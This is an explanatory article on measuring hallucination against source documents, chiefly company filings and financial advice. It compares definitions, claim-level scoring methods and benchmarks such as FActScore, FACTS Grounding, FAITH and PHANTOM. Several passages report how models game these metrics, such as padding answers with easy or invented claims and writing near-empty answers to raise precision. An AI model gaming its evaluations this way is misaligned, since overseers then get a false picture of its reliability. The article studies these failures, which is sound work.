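# Measuring hallucination against source documents in high-stakes advice when the truth is contested

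## What counts as a hallucination when there is a source document?

A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. This training lets it answer questions about a pension, a tenancy agreement or a drug dose fluently, but some of its answers state claims as fact without the support they need. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. This definition does not specify whether the support must come from a document given to the model or from the state of the world, and the two do not always agree.

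A model can answer from its training alone, or it can work from documents. Most simply, the user pastes the document into the prompt, the text given to the model. If there are too many documents, a search program first picks out passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write investment memos about 30 companies. They put the company documents in the prompt for two of the systems and ran the other two as agents from a command line. In all of these arrangements, the model can still draw on its training. An answer about last year's revenue may therefore combine a figure from the document with a detail from a news article in the training data, without showing the reader which came from where.

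Much of the research on financial answers uses company filings as the source documents. The best known is the Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It contains audited financial statements, a description of the business and its risks, and management's account of the year, including the estimates and assumptions that shape the figures. The company writes the report, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, according to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from its Office of Investor Education and Advocacy. An answer that matches a filing can still be wrong if the filing is wrong, so Luo and colleagues describe their labels as recording only a match with the company's disclosures.

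### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful if the source document supports every claim in it, and factually correct if every claim is true, whether or not the document supports it. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) may use either criterion and report the result as a hallucination rate.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. Their notation can be shortened a little by treating an answer $a$ as the set of its claims $c$. Let $R$ be the reference, the stored answer or document that serves as the standard. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. $V(c)$ means that the claim is specific enough to verify, and $T(c)$ that it is true. In each formula $y$ is 1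 for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \exists c \in a : R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \exists c \in a : (R \models \neg c) \lor (V(c) \land \neg T(c))$$

An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual-correctness test only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is specific enough to check (a date, a name, a number) and is false. The tests can give different results when an answer makes a claim the reference never mentions, because the reference neither supports nor contradicts it.

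Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases, which the table illustrates with quiz questions. The question is about the capital of France in the first three rows and the colour of a clear sky in the last.

| Case | Reference | Model's answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone | Paris | Paris | passes | passes |
| Right answer, false detail added | Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | fails | fails |
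| Wrong answer | Paris | Lyon | fails | fails |
| Right answer, true detail added | Blue | Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean | fails | passes |

The tests disagree only in the last row, and which verdict is right depends on the task. When the answer key is a single word, counting a true elaboration as a hallucination seems absurd, but automatic graders applying the faithfulness criterion often did so in experiments by Valjakka and colleagues. The researchers accept that faithfulness is often the right target when the model has a document to work from. Someone who asks what an annual report contains wants to be able to find each figure in the report, so a true figure from elsewhere defeats the purpose.

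The second formula is also an imperfect test of truth. Its first half counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, even when the model is correcting a mistake in the reference. It also does not count vague answers such as "I am not sure" as hallucinations, because they assert nothing false. Both formulas give one verdict for the whole answer, so a long memo with a single wrong date gets the same verdict as one that is wrong throughout.

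### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

An older distinction divides unsupported claims by where their material comes from. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people mark whatever the source did not support in one-sentence machine summaries of BBC news articles. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material from outside. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One summary described Khan as a former mayor, which was an intrinsic hallucination. Another gave the year as 2016, which was correct but counted as an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not mention the year.

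Later work defines the terms more strictly. An intrinsic hallucination now means one that contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds a claim that can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a financial example of an intrinsic error. In a made-up news article, a company called TechCorp earns quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. If the model had added that the chief executive was about to retire, which the article doesn't mention, that would have been an extrinsic hallucination.

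Extrinsic does not mean false. Maynez and colleagues call unsupported but true content a "factual hallucination", and they found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate it. Their own view was that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true. In their sample it seldom was, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those summaries came from the systems of 2020, however, and the share could be very different for a current model with far more accurate background knowledge to draw on. (To add to the confusion, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, so the word now has two meanings.)

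All of this assumes agreement on what the source is and when it takes priority. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose prompt includes a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well count that as a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test state in advance which body of facts counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict (the conflict policy). Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and only false claims make an answer a hallucination. This is more lenient than the faithfulness formula, under which an unknown claim is enough for an answer to fail.

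### The quarrel over the word

Not everyone accepts the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also chose "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where it means false content that a system presents with confidence. NIST notes that some commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection may apply to "confabulation", since neurologists use it to describe human patients.

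Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, give confabulation narrower but conflicting senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choice of words). For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist however the question is rephrased or the sampling settings are changed. If any such change produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", and the sotorasib mistake would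 be one.

The choice of definition makes little difference when scoring answers against a document, because a grader with one answer and one filing can see whether the filing supports a claim, but not what produced the claim or whether the model would repeat it if the question were rephrased. The one substantive disagreement is about confidence. Kim and colleagues would count only errors that the model states without any sign of doubt, but only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited include confidence or plausibility in their definition.

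### What advice is made of

Unlike the answer to a reading-test question, advice can rarely be found entirely in the source document. Suppose a customer asks whether to keep shares in a retailer. The model replies that revenue was $2.1 billion, up 5% from the year before, that sales will grow again next year, and that the customer should keep the shares. The retailer's filing can settle the reported revenue and the calculated growth rate, but not the forecast or the recommendation.

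The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) already requires people who publish investment recommendations in the European Union to distinguish facts from interpretations, estimates and opinions. They must also label forecasts as forecasts and give the material assumptions behind them.

Reported facts are the easiest to check, provided that the grader compares figures for the same company, period, unit and accounting basis. Calculations take more work because a filing may give both years' revenues but not the growth rate. *FinGround* (2026) describes a checking system that identifies the formula a claim implies, finds the inputs in the tables and redoes the calculation, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. Identifying the formula is the least reliable step because, as *VeriFin* (2026) notes, a filing may not define the measure that someone derives from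 it, and two reasonable definitions of a profit margin can give different answers.

Even a company's own statements often can't be checked against their context. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took 1,124 short stretches of text from management's discussion of the year in nine companies' annual reports. Financial experts judged whether a reader could recover each stretch from its context, chiefly the report's tables, if it were blanked out. They judged 300 recoverable, 212 by lookup alone and 88 by calculation. For the rest, nearly three quarters of the sample, the context was not enough to determine what management had written.

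Companies publish forecasts too, so graders need to distinguish reporting a forecast from making one. "Management expects sales to grow by 3%" reports what management wrote, and a grader can look it up. "Sales will grow by 3%" is a prediction that no document from this year can confirm. A model that turns the first statement into the second has changed the kind of claim. A recommendation such as "hold" has even less support in the source, because it depends on a forecast and on the customer's age, debts and tolerance for losses, which a 10-K does not contain.

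A bare recommendation fails the faithfulness test because nothing in the filing supports it, but it passes the factual-correctness test because it is not a specific fact and the filing does not contradict it. Neither test measures whether the advice is good. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling content outside direct factual checking "not applicable". Depending on the system, between 8.4% and 19.1% of claims received this label. Their instructions prohibited unsupported ratings and price targets, so the share is probably higher in ordinary investment advice.

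### Four ways to lack a ground truth

Saying that a hard-to-check claim has no ground truth, meaning no settled answer to score against, conflates four different situations.

Sometimes the source document just lacks the evidence needed to check a claim. A retailer's filing will not contain a rival's profit margin, but the rival's filing may, and a grader with both documents could settle the claim. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer, usefully distinguishes questions that lack a key detail from questions that would have no agreed answer even with more detail.

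Sometimes the sources conflict. A company can amend an earlier filing, or report its profit both under standard accounting rules and by its own adjusted measure, and the numbers will differ even though nobody has made an error. The grader may need only a rule about which document or measure takes precedence.

Qualified people can also read the same documents and disagree. Two competent accountants may defend different estimates of the likely cost of a pending lawsuit, because the estimate depends on judgment. A rule about which document takes precedence can't resolve this disagreement, and a single stored answer would only reflect the judgment of whichever accountant the benchmark's designers asked.

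Finally, the question may be about values or the future. How much risk a person of sixty should accept for a higher income depends on what that person cares about, and more expertise does not settle it. Next year's sales will eventually be known, but too late to be used in scoring. In practice the four situations overlap (experts often disagree about a forecast because some of the evidence is missing), but an extra document, a rule of precedence and a second expert address different problems.

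### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Precision, recall and F1 recur in this research. Precision is the share of a system's output that is right. For an answer, this is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. For a detector, which is a system that flags hallucinated answers, it is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of what a system should have produced that it did produce. For a detector, this is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. For an answer, someone has to decide how many claims it should contain, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) follows a scoring method that uses the median number of supported claims across all the models' responses in the same subject area. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, or $2PR/(P+R)$. It is low if either is low, so a model cannot earn a high score by making one safe claim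 and stopping.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa will be zero. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, two human annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is 0.81.

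## How is an answer scored against its source, step by step?

Suppose a company's annual report gives revenue of $4.2 billion, up from $4.0 billion the year before, $1.1 billion of debt due in 2028 and a dividend of $0.80 a share. A customer considering buying the shares pastes the report into a model. The model writes that revenue grew 5% to $4.2 billion, the debt is due in 2027, the dividend was $0.80 and the head office is in Ohio. It adds that the dividend has risen for 20 years and will stay in place next year, so the shares suit someone who needs income.

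The usual way to score this answer is to break it into claims and check them one at a time. The grader, normally another language model, first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, each containing one piece of information. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because a single verdict on a sentence that mixes supported and unsupported information is wrong about part of it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which made this procedure standard, found that 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote were mixed in this way.

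There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. The customer's answer makes eight claims, but a grader that treated "revenue was $4.2 billion, up 5%" as one claim would count seven. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran the same extraction software twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two people checked 300 of the extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. *FinGround*, the checking system for company filings, uses the same prompt to split every system's answers, so that a model does not look better just because its answers were split into more claims.

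Next, the grader rewrites each claim so it can be understood on its own, a step called decontextualisation. "It has risen for 20 years" could be about revenue, so the grader changes "it" to "the company's dividend". But *DnDScore* (2024) found that the rewritten claims pick up information from neighbouring claims. If the forecast becomes "the company's dividend of $0.80 will stay in place next year", the grader checks the $0.80 a second time and would count a mistake in that figure twice.

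The grader then looks for the passage that bears on the claim. A short report can go into the prompt whole, but a long filing needs a search, which can miss the passage. For numbers, *FinGround* extracts the value, unit, period and company from the claim and matches them against table cells. If it finds no relevant passage, it labels the claim "unverifiable" instead of accepting it. This default is safer, but a failed search can cause a supported claim to be labeled unverifiable.

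Finally, the grader labels each claim and combines the labels into a score. The table below shows the labels for the customer's answer, with the report's own figures taken as correct in the last column.

| Claim | Against the report | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4.2 billion | supported | true |
| Revenue grew 5% | supported, by calculation | true |
| The debt is due in 2027 | contradicted | false |
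| The dividend was $0.80 | supported | true |
| The head office is in Ohio | unsupported | true |
| The dividend has risen for 20 years | unsupported | nobody has checked |
| The dividend will stay in place next year | unsupported | not yet known |
| The shares suit someone who needs income | unsupported | a judgment |

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Min and colleagues defined the score of a response $y$ as the share of its claims that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports. With $A_y$ for the list of claims in the response:

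$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, so the customer's answer scores 3/8. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not refuse.

To try this out, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems date from 2023, and their scores are no guide to current models. Because the checking cost about $4 a biography, they built an automatic version, whose estimates of a system's score came within two percentage points of the human ones. They then ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models.

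The formula rests on three stated assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia were chosen because the assumptions roughly hold there. Even so, of 30 unsupported claims examined from PerplexityAI, five were subjective statements and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia. Advice about shares fits the assumptions much less well.

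In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with a search engine. Their system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits a response into facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops those that are irrelevant to the question and searches the web for evidence on the rest. This lets SAFE grade answers on almost any topic, but its score doesn't show whether an answer matches a particular document. According to Bang and colleagues, the original version used GPT-3.5 and Google results.

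Wei and colleagues also added recall, which FActScore lacks. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in a response and $K$ is the number a reader would want, recall is $\min(1, S/K)$. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. The choice of $K$ can change the score a lot. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178.

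The most common successor is VeriScore, introduced by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who objected that FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as if evidence could prove it true or false. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, describes these as claims about a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. VeriScore reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of task, such as biographies, does not necessarily predict its score on another, which is a reason not to treat a general factuality score as a score for financial answers.

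Later work has mostly made the procedure more efficient or harder to game. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the grader is already confident. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with a trained agent that groups related claims and reuses evidence it has already found. Several model generations after the original methods, FActScore and SAFE, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still used both, with GPT-5.4 splitting the text into claims and checking them.

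### FACTS Grounding

In Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, a grader reads the whole response without splitting it and gives one verdict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version as part of a suite of four tests. The other three cover questions about images, questions that a model must answer from memory, and questions that need a web search.

Each item in the grounding test combines a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents come from finance, law, medicine, retail and technology, and are up to 32,000 tokens long (very roughly 24,000 English words). The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that required expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can report what a financial document contains, but not that it can work out a growth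 rate or give advice.

A response has to pass two checks, and the first is whether it answers the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That response is completely faithful to the document but useless to the user. Without the first check, a model could earn a near-perfect score by always being vague.

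The second check is whether the response is grounded, and here a single informative claim without support in the prompt is enough to fail it. (Cheng and colleagues describe the checks in the opposite order, while the diagram that Google DeepMind (2024) published for the original version puts the answering check first. The order makes no difference to the score, since a response must pass both.)

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response, and the benchmark averages their scores because models tend to favour their own output. The first version used three older graders. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the current pair agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time. About four in five of those responses were acceptable, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed more often. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the pair using a measure that gives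 equal weight to spotting good and bad responses, but differences of a point or two between models are too small to take seriously.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the grounding test with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). But Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across the whole suite, 68.8%, because of its results on memory and web search. For choosing a model to read annual reports, the grounding score is more relevant than the average.

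The most recent standings available are from March 2026, in The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, which means about a quarter of its responses still failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest suite average, 67.71%. This is lower than the figure Cheng and colleagues gave for the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the leaderboard may have dropped or rescored that model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle, the data-science platform that runs the leaderboard, keeps part of each test private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

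### One answer, five scores

The labels in the table above give at least five defensible ways to score the customer's answer.

| What counts as an error | Claims counted | Errors | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the report does not support | all eight | debt date, head office, dividend history, forecast, recommendation | 5/8 (62.5%) |
| Only what the report contradicts | all eight | debt date | 1/8 (12.5%) |
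| Anything the report does not support, leaving out the forecast and the recommendation | six | debt date, head office, dividend history | 3/6 (50%) |
| Only false claims, among those whose truth is known | five | debt date | 1/5 (20%) |
| One error fails the whole answer | one answer | at least one | fails |

*FinGround* computes its hallucination rate in the first way, dividing the total of contradicted and unverifiable claims by all claims. VeriScore is closest to the third, and FACTS Grounding works like the last. Someone who read "12.5%" in one paper and "62.5%" in another might conclude that the second model was five times worse, when both figures could describe the same paragraph.

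The choice of which facts to count in the denominator can matter as much for real systems. Min and colleagues labeled some facts as irrelevant to the biography, and the arithmetic of their results shows that these stayed in the denominator and counted against the model. PerplexityAI had many irrelevant facts because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving them out raises its score from 71.5% to roughly 85%.

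The choice of source also changes the numerator. If the grader may search the web, the Ohio claim becomes supported, and the grader can probably settle the claim about 20 years of dividend rises. Amatya and colleagues measured this effect on biographies by checking the same claims against web results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. For methods that produced long responses, precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, and the ranking of the methods changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Most of the others were presumably not false, since an encyclopedia article leaves out a lot.

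### What each way of counting rewards

A developer who trains a model to do well on a score will get whatever behavior the score rewards. If every unsupported claim counts against the model, the score rewards staying inside the document. A customer wants that from a summary of an annual report, but it also means the model scores best by giving no advice, since neither the forecast nor the recommendation can be found in the report.

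Counting only contradictions has the opposite fault. A model that is uncertain about when the debt is due can avoid the penalty by inventing something the report never mentions, such as a friendly relationship with the banks. Worse, each invented claim increases the denominator, so eight more would cut the customer's rate from 1/8 to 1/16.

Leaving out forecasts and recommendations seems fairer, since the report could not have settled them, but it exempts the part of the answer the customer is most likely to act on. It also encourages the model to present facts as opinions. This rule counts "The dividend has risen for 20 years" as an error, but probably not "this looks like a dependable dividend". Of the five rules, counting only claims with a known truth value comes closest to measuring factual correctness. But someone has to find out the truth, and the harder a claim is to look up, the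 more likely it is to be left out of the count.

Failing the whole answer for one error leaves the least room to inflate a score by changing how many claims are counted, and it suits a customer who will not check anything. But it penalizes long answers. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with eight claims would pass 66% of the time and one with forty claims only 13% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual drop would be less steep. A model can respond by saying less, so FACTS Grounding separately checks that the answer says enough.

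Short answers also score well on plain precision. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could raise its FActScore by refusing more often or writing fewer facts. They found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so stopping early helps. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared five published methods for training models to be more factual. After training with one method, the model wrote biographies of a single short sentence, averaging 0.6 claims against 27.6 for the untrained model. It had the highest precision of all, 0.374 against 0.351, but its recall fell from 0.472 to 0.019.

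On another set of questions, the same model often gave answers with no claims. Amatya and colleagues scored the precision of these answers as zero, which lowered the model's average precision to 0.101. If they had excluded the empty answers, the average would have been 0.781, and a reader who saw only that number would have thought a nearly useless model was accurate.

F1@K penalizes short answers but not padding, as the customer's answer shows. Suppose six supported claims are enough, so $K = 6$.

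| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue figure alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The original answer | 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| The original plus twelve easy facts from the report | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The padded answer contains every error of the original and scores twice as well. It is no better for the customer, who now has to find the wrong debt date among details such as the company's postal address and its auditor's name. $K$ also depends on which models are compared, because VeriScore takes it from their answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models can move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

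*Core* (2024) describes two kinds of padding that raise precision: claims so vague that they are bound to be true, and repetitions of whatever the model is surest of. It counts only informative claims that have not already appeared. True but irrelevant claims also raise precision. For each method that wrote at length, Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. When they stopped giving credit for these claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied requests. One training method used a reward that rose with the number of irrelevant claims, which encouraged the model to pad. Their human check suggests that the relevance filter removes too much, so these drops in precision are upper limits.

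For answers that rest on a document, the most informative report would probably state how many claims were supported, contradicted and unsupported, how many were forecasts or recommendations, and how often the model failed to answer. Although readers can't recover these counts from a rate, counts for each answer let them calculate every rate above except the one based on known truth values, which also requires someone to check the unsupported claims against the world.

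### Should errors count according to the harm they do?

All of these rates treat a wrong head office and a wrong debt date as equally bad. This follows from FActScore's second assumption, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps. The wrong debt date is much worse for the customer, because a company that has to repay $1.1 billion a year earlier than expected might cut its dividend, while the wrong head office wouldn't lose anyone money.

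The obvious fix is to give each claim a weight $w_i$ and divide the weight of the errors by the total weight:

$$H = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is an error. If the debt date, the forecast and the recommendation each have a weight of 5 and the other claims a weight of 1, the total is 20. The contradiction rate doubles from 12.5% to 25%, and the rate for everything unsupported goes from 62.5% to 85%. Weighting also makes padding less profitable, because easy facts would carry little weight.

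A weight of 5 is hard to justify because a benchmark usually has no information about the reader, and different mistakes in the same answer would harm a retired person living on dividends and a trader who plans to sell next week. Weights also give the test's designer another choice that affects the score, and two benchmarks with different weights would be even harder to compare than two with different denominators.

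The image test in the FACTS suite partly accounts for how important each fact is. For each question, people list the relevant facts and mark the essential ones, which a response must cover. But a response fails if it contradicts any fact, essential or not. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black. The test therefore separates important omissions from unimportant ones but treats all errors alike, even though errors are what cost people money in financial advice.

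A cruder but possibly better method is to keep the unweighted rate and report next to it how many answers contained an error that could have changed the customer's decision. Graders still have to judge which errors those are, and they will sometimes disagree. But their judgments are visible in a separate number, where a model can't make up for a wrong repayment date by getting twelve addresses right.

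## What do the financial benchmarks test, and what have they found?

Financial benchmarks test two kinds of system. Some test models that produce figures or answers from a company's filing, and count their mistakes. Others test detectors that judge whether the filing supports an existing answer. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website needs both results. With a detector that catches 90% of hallucinated answers, 5% of all the chatbot's answers would be undetected hallucinations if half of its answers were hallucinated, but only 0.5% would be if 5% were hallucinated.

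### Models that write: restoring numbers from annual reports

The main part of FAITH, the test by Zhang and colleagues, uses annual reports that 453 large US companies filed in 2024. Software hides a number in a sentence from management's discussion of the year, and the model has to restore it using the report's tables and the sentences on either side. The company's own figure serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write one. Before comparing the two figures, the scoring program rounds both to the precision of the less precise one, so "$1.23 billion" matches "$1,230 million".

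Asking a model to recover a hidden number is fair only if the context determines that number. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each number was recoverable, and kept the 2,406 that all three said were. In a smaller trial, human experts agreed with 276 of 287 such unanimous judgments. But the same three models then took the test, which excluded any number that one of them had judged unrecoverable. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may have made the test a little too easy.

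The table gives the percentage of numbers that four of the sixteen models restored correctly, by the calculation required.

| Model | All | Lookup (1,606) | One measure across periods or categories (635) | Two measures (135) | Several steps (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
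| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the calculations get harder, and that even the best models fail on 10–20% of the hardest ones. The 10–20% figure rests on ten numbers, of which Gemini got one wrong and Claude two. Accuracy did fall with difficulty for GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Llama did better on calculations with two measures than on plain lookup. (Claude's 82.6% is probably a misprint, since its other scores imply a figure above 90%.) All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

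Some of the mistakes had little to do with financial reasoning. Llama often found the right figure but left off its scale, writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these omissions alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In another example, the models had to work out a hidden figure, the amount a fund had paid for 90% of a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini also used a table showing that an 18.1% share of the property carried $7.2 million of mortgage debt. It calculated that the whole debt was about $39.7 million and subtracted this from the price. It then took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million. FAITH's error rate includes all wrong numbers, whatever their cause, so it counts $55.9 million as a hallucination even though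 the two models left out the mortgage debt and invented nothing.

### Detectors: searching long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests hallucination detectors. It uses excerpts of about 500 tokens from four kinds of US filing: annual reports, announcements of major events, summaries of investment funds, and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Llama 3.3 70B wrote faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about the excerpts, and human experts checked some of them. Ji and colleagues then kept the questions and answers the same but surrounded each excerpt with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end.

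Detection got worse as the documents got longer, and Ji and colleagues conclude that models without special training have severe difficulty with long filings. Training a small model on PHANTOM's data improved its detection considerably. In the blog post *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, Thrift (2026) reports that the best F1 score was 0.882 and that one model with 7 billion parameters performed close to chance.

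However, a detector may be able to do well without using the filing. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while at least half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and classify at least 75% of the answers correctly. Its F1 would be at least 0.80, not far below the best score in Thrift's post. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to flag long answers, but length would be a poor sign of hallucination in a chatbot that explains its advice.

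PHANTOM's errors are also mostly of one kind. Ji and colleagues classified 81.3% of them as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and 0.8% as contradictions. To study a more varied set, Chen and colleagues had a model try to plant nine kinds of error in the answer to each of 454 PHANTOM questions. A second pass checked whether each attempt had produced a hallucination.

A detector based on a language model then missed 5.3% of the invented regulatory claims and 6.8% of the changed numbers, but 26.4% of the unsupported inferences and 38.2% of the errors in reasoning. It missed 46.8% of the errors written in PHANTOM's own style. Surprisingly, it was better at catching small edits than answers that differed greatly from the correct one. This is discouraging for checking advice, where the figures are often right and the errors are in what the model infers from them.

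Chen and colleagues also describe an improved detector, which first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then names the type of error. Its accuracy on the first step was 95.6%, compared with 80.2% for the original detector. But 3,654 of the 4,086 test answers were hallucinated, and the rest were failed attempts to plant an error. A program that called every answer hallucinated would have scored 89.4%, higher than the original detector. The set contains no ordinary faithful answers, so the 95.6% does not show how often the improved detector would raise false alarms in a real service, where most answers are presumably right.

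A more serious problem is that the improved detector receives the correct answer along with the filing, whereas a bank has no correct answer when a customer asks a new question. The 95.6% therefore mainly measures how well a model can tell that one answer differs from another, which is much easier than checking an answer against a long document. If the original detector also received the correct answer, that could explain why its miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% whatever the length of the document, even though length mattered in PHANTOM's own experiments.

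### Adding structured facts

Some financial systems supplement the text of a filing with a knowledge graph, a collection of short facts that a program has extracted and stored in a fixed form. For example, one fact might link Procter & Gamble to the value "4%, fiscal year 2024" through the relation "guides on". The extraction program makes mistakes, and *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested how these mistakes affect hallucination detectors.

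The benchmark by Kumar and colleagues has 755 questions and answers about the annual reports of 57 large US companies. The model Qwen3 235B wrote the questions and answers, and nobody deliberately added errors. Nine AI researchers and engineers labelled 513 of the answers as grounded and 242 as hallucinated, with one person judging each answer. The 32% hallucination rate does not estimate how often the model errs, because Kumar and colleagues chose pages on which an automatic filter had already flagged at least one answer.

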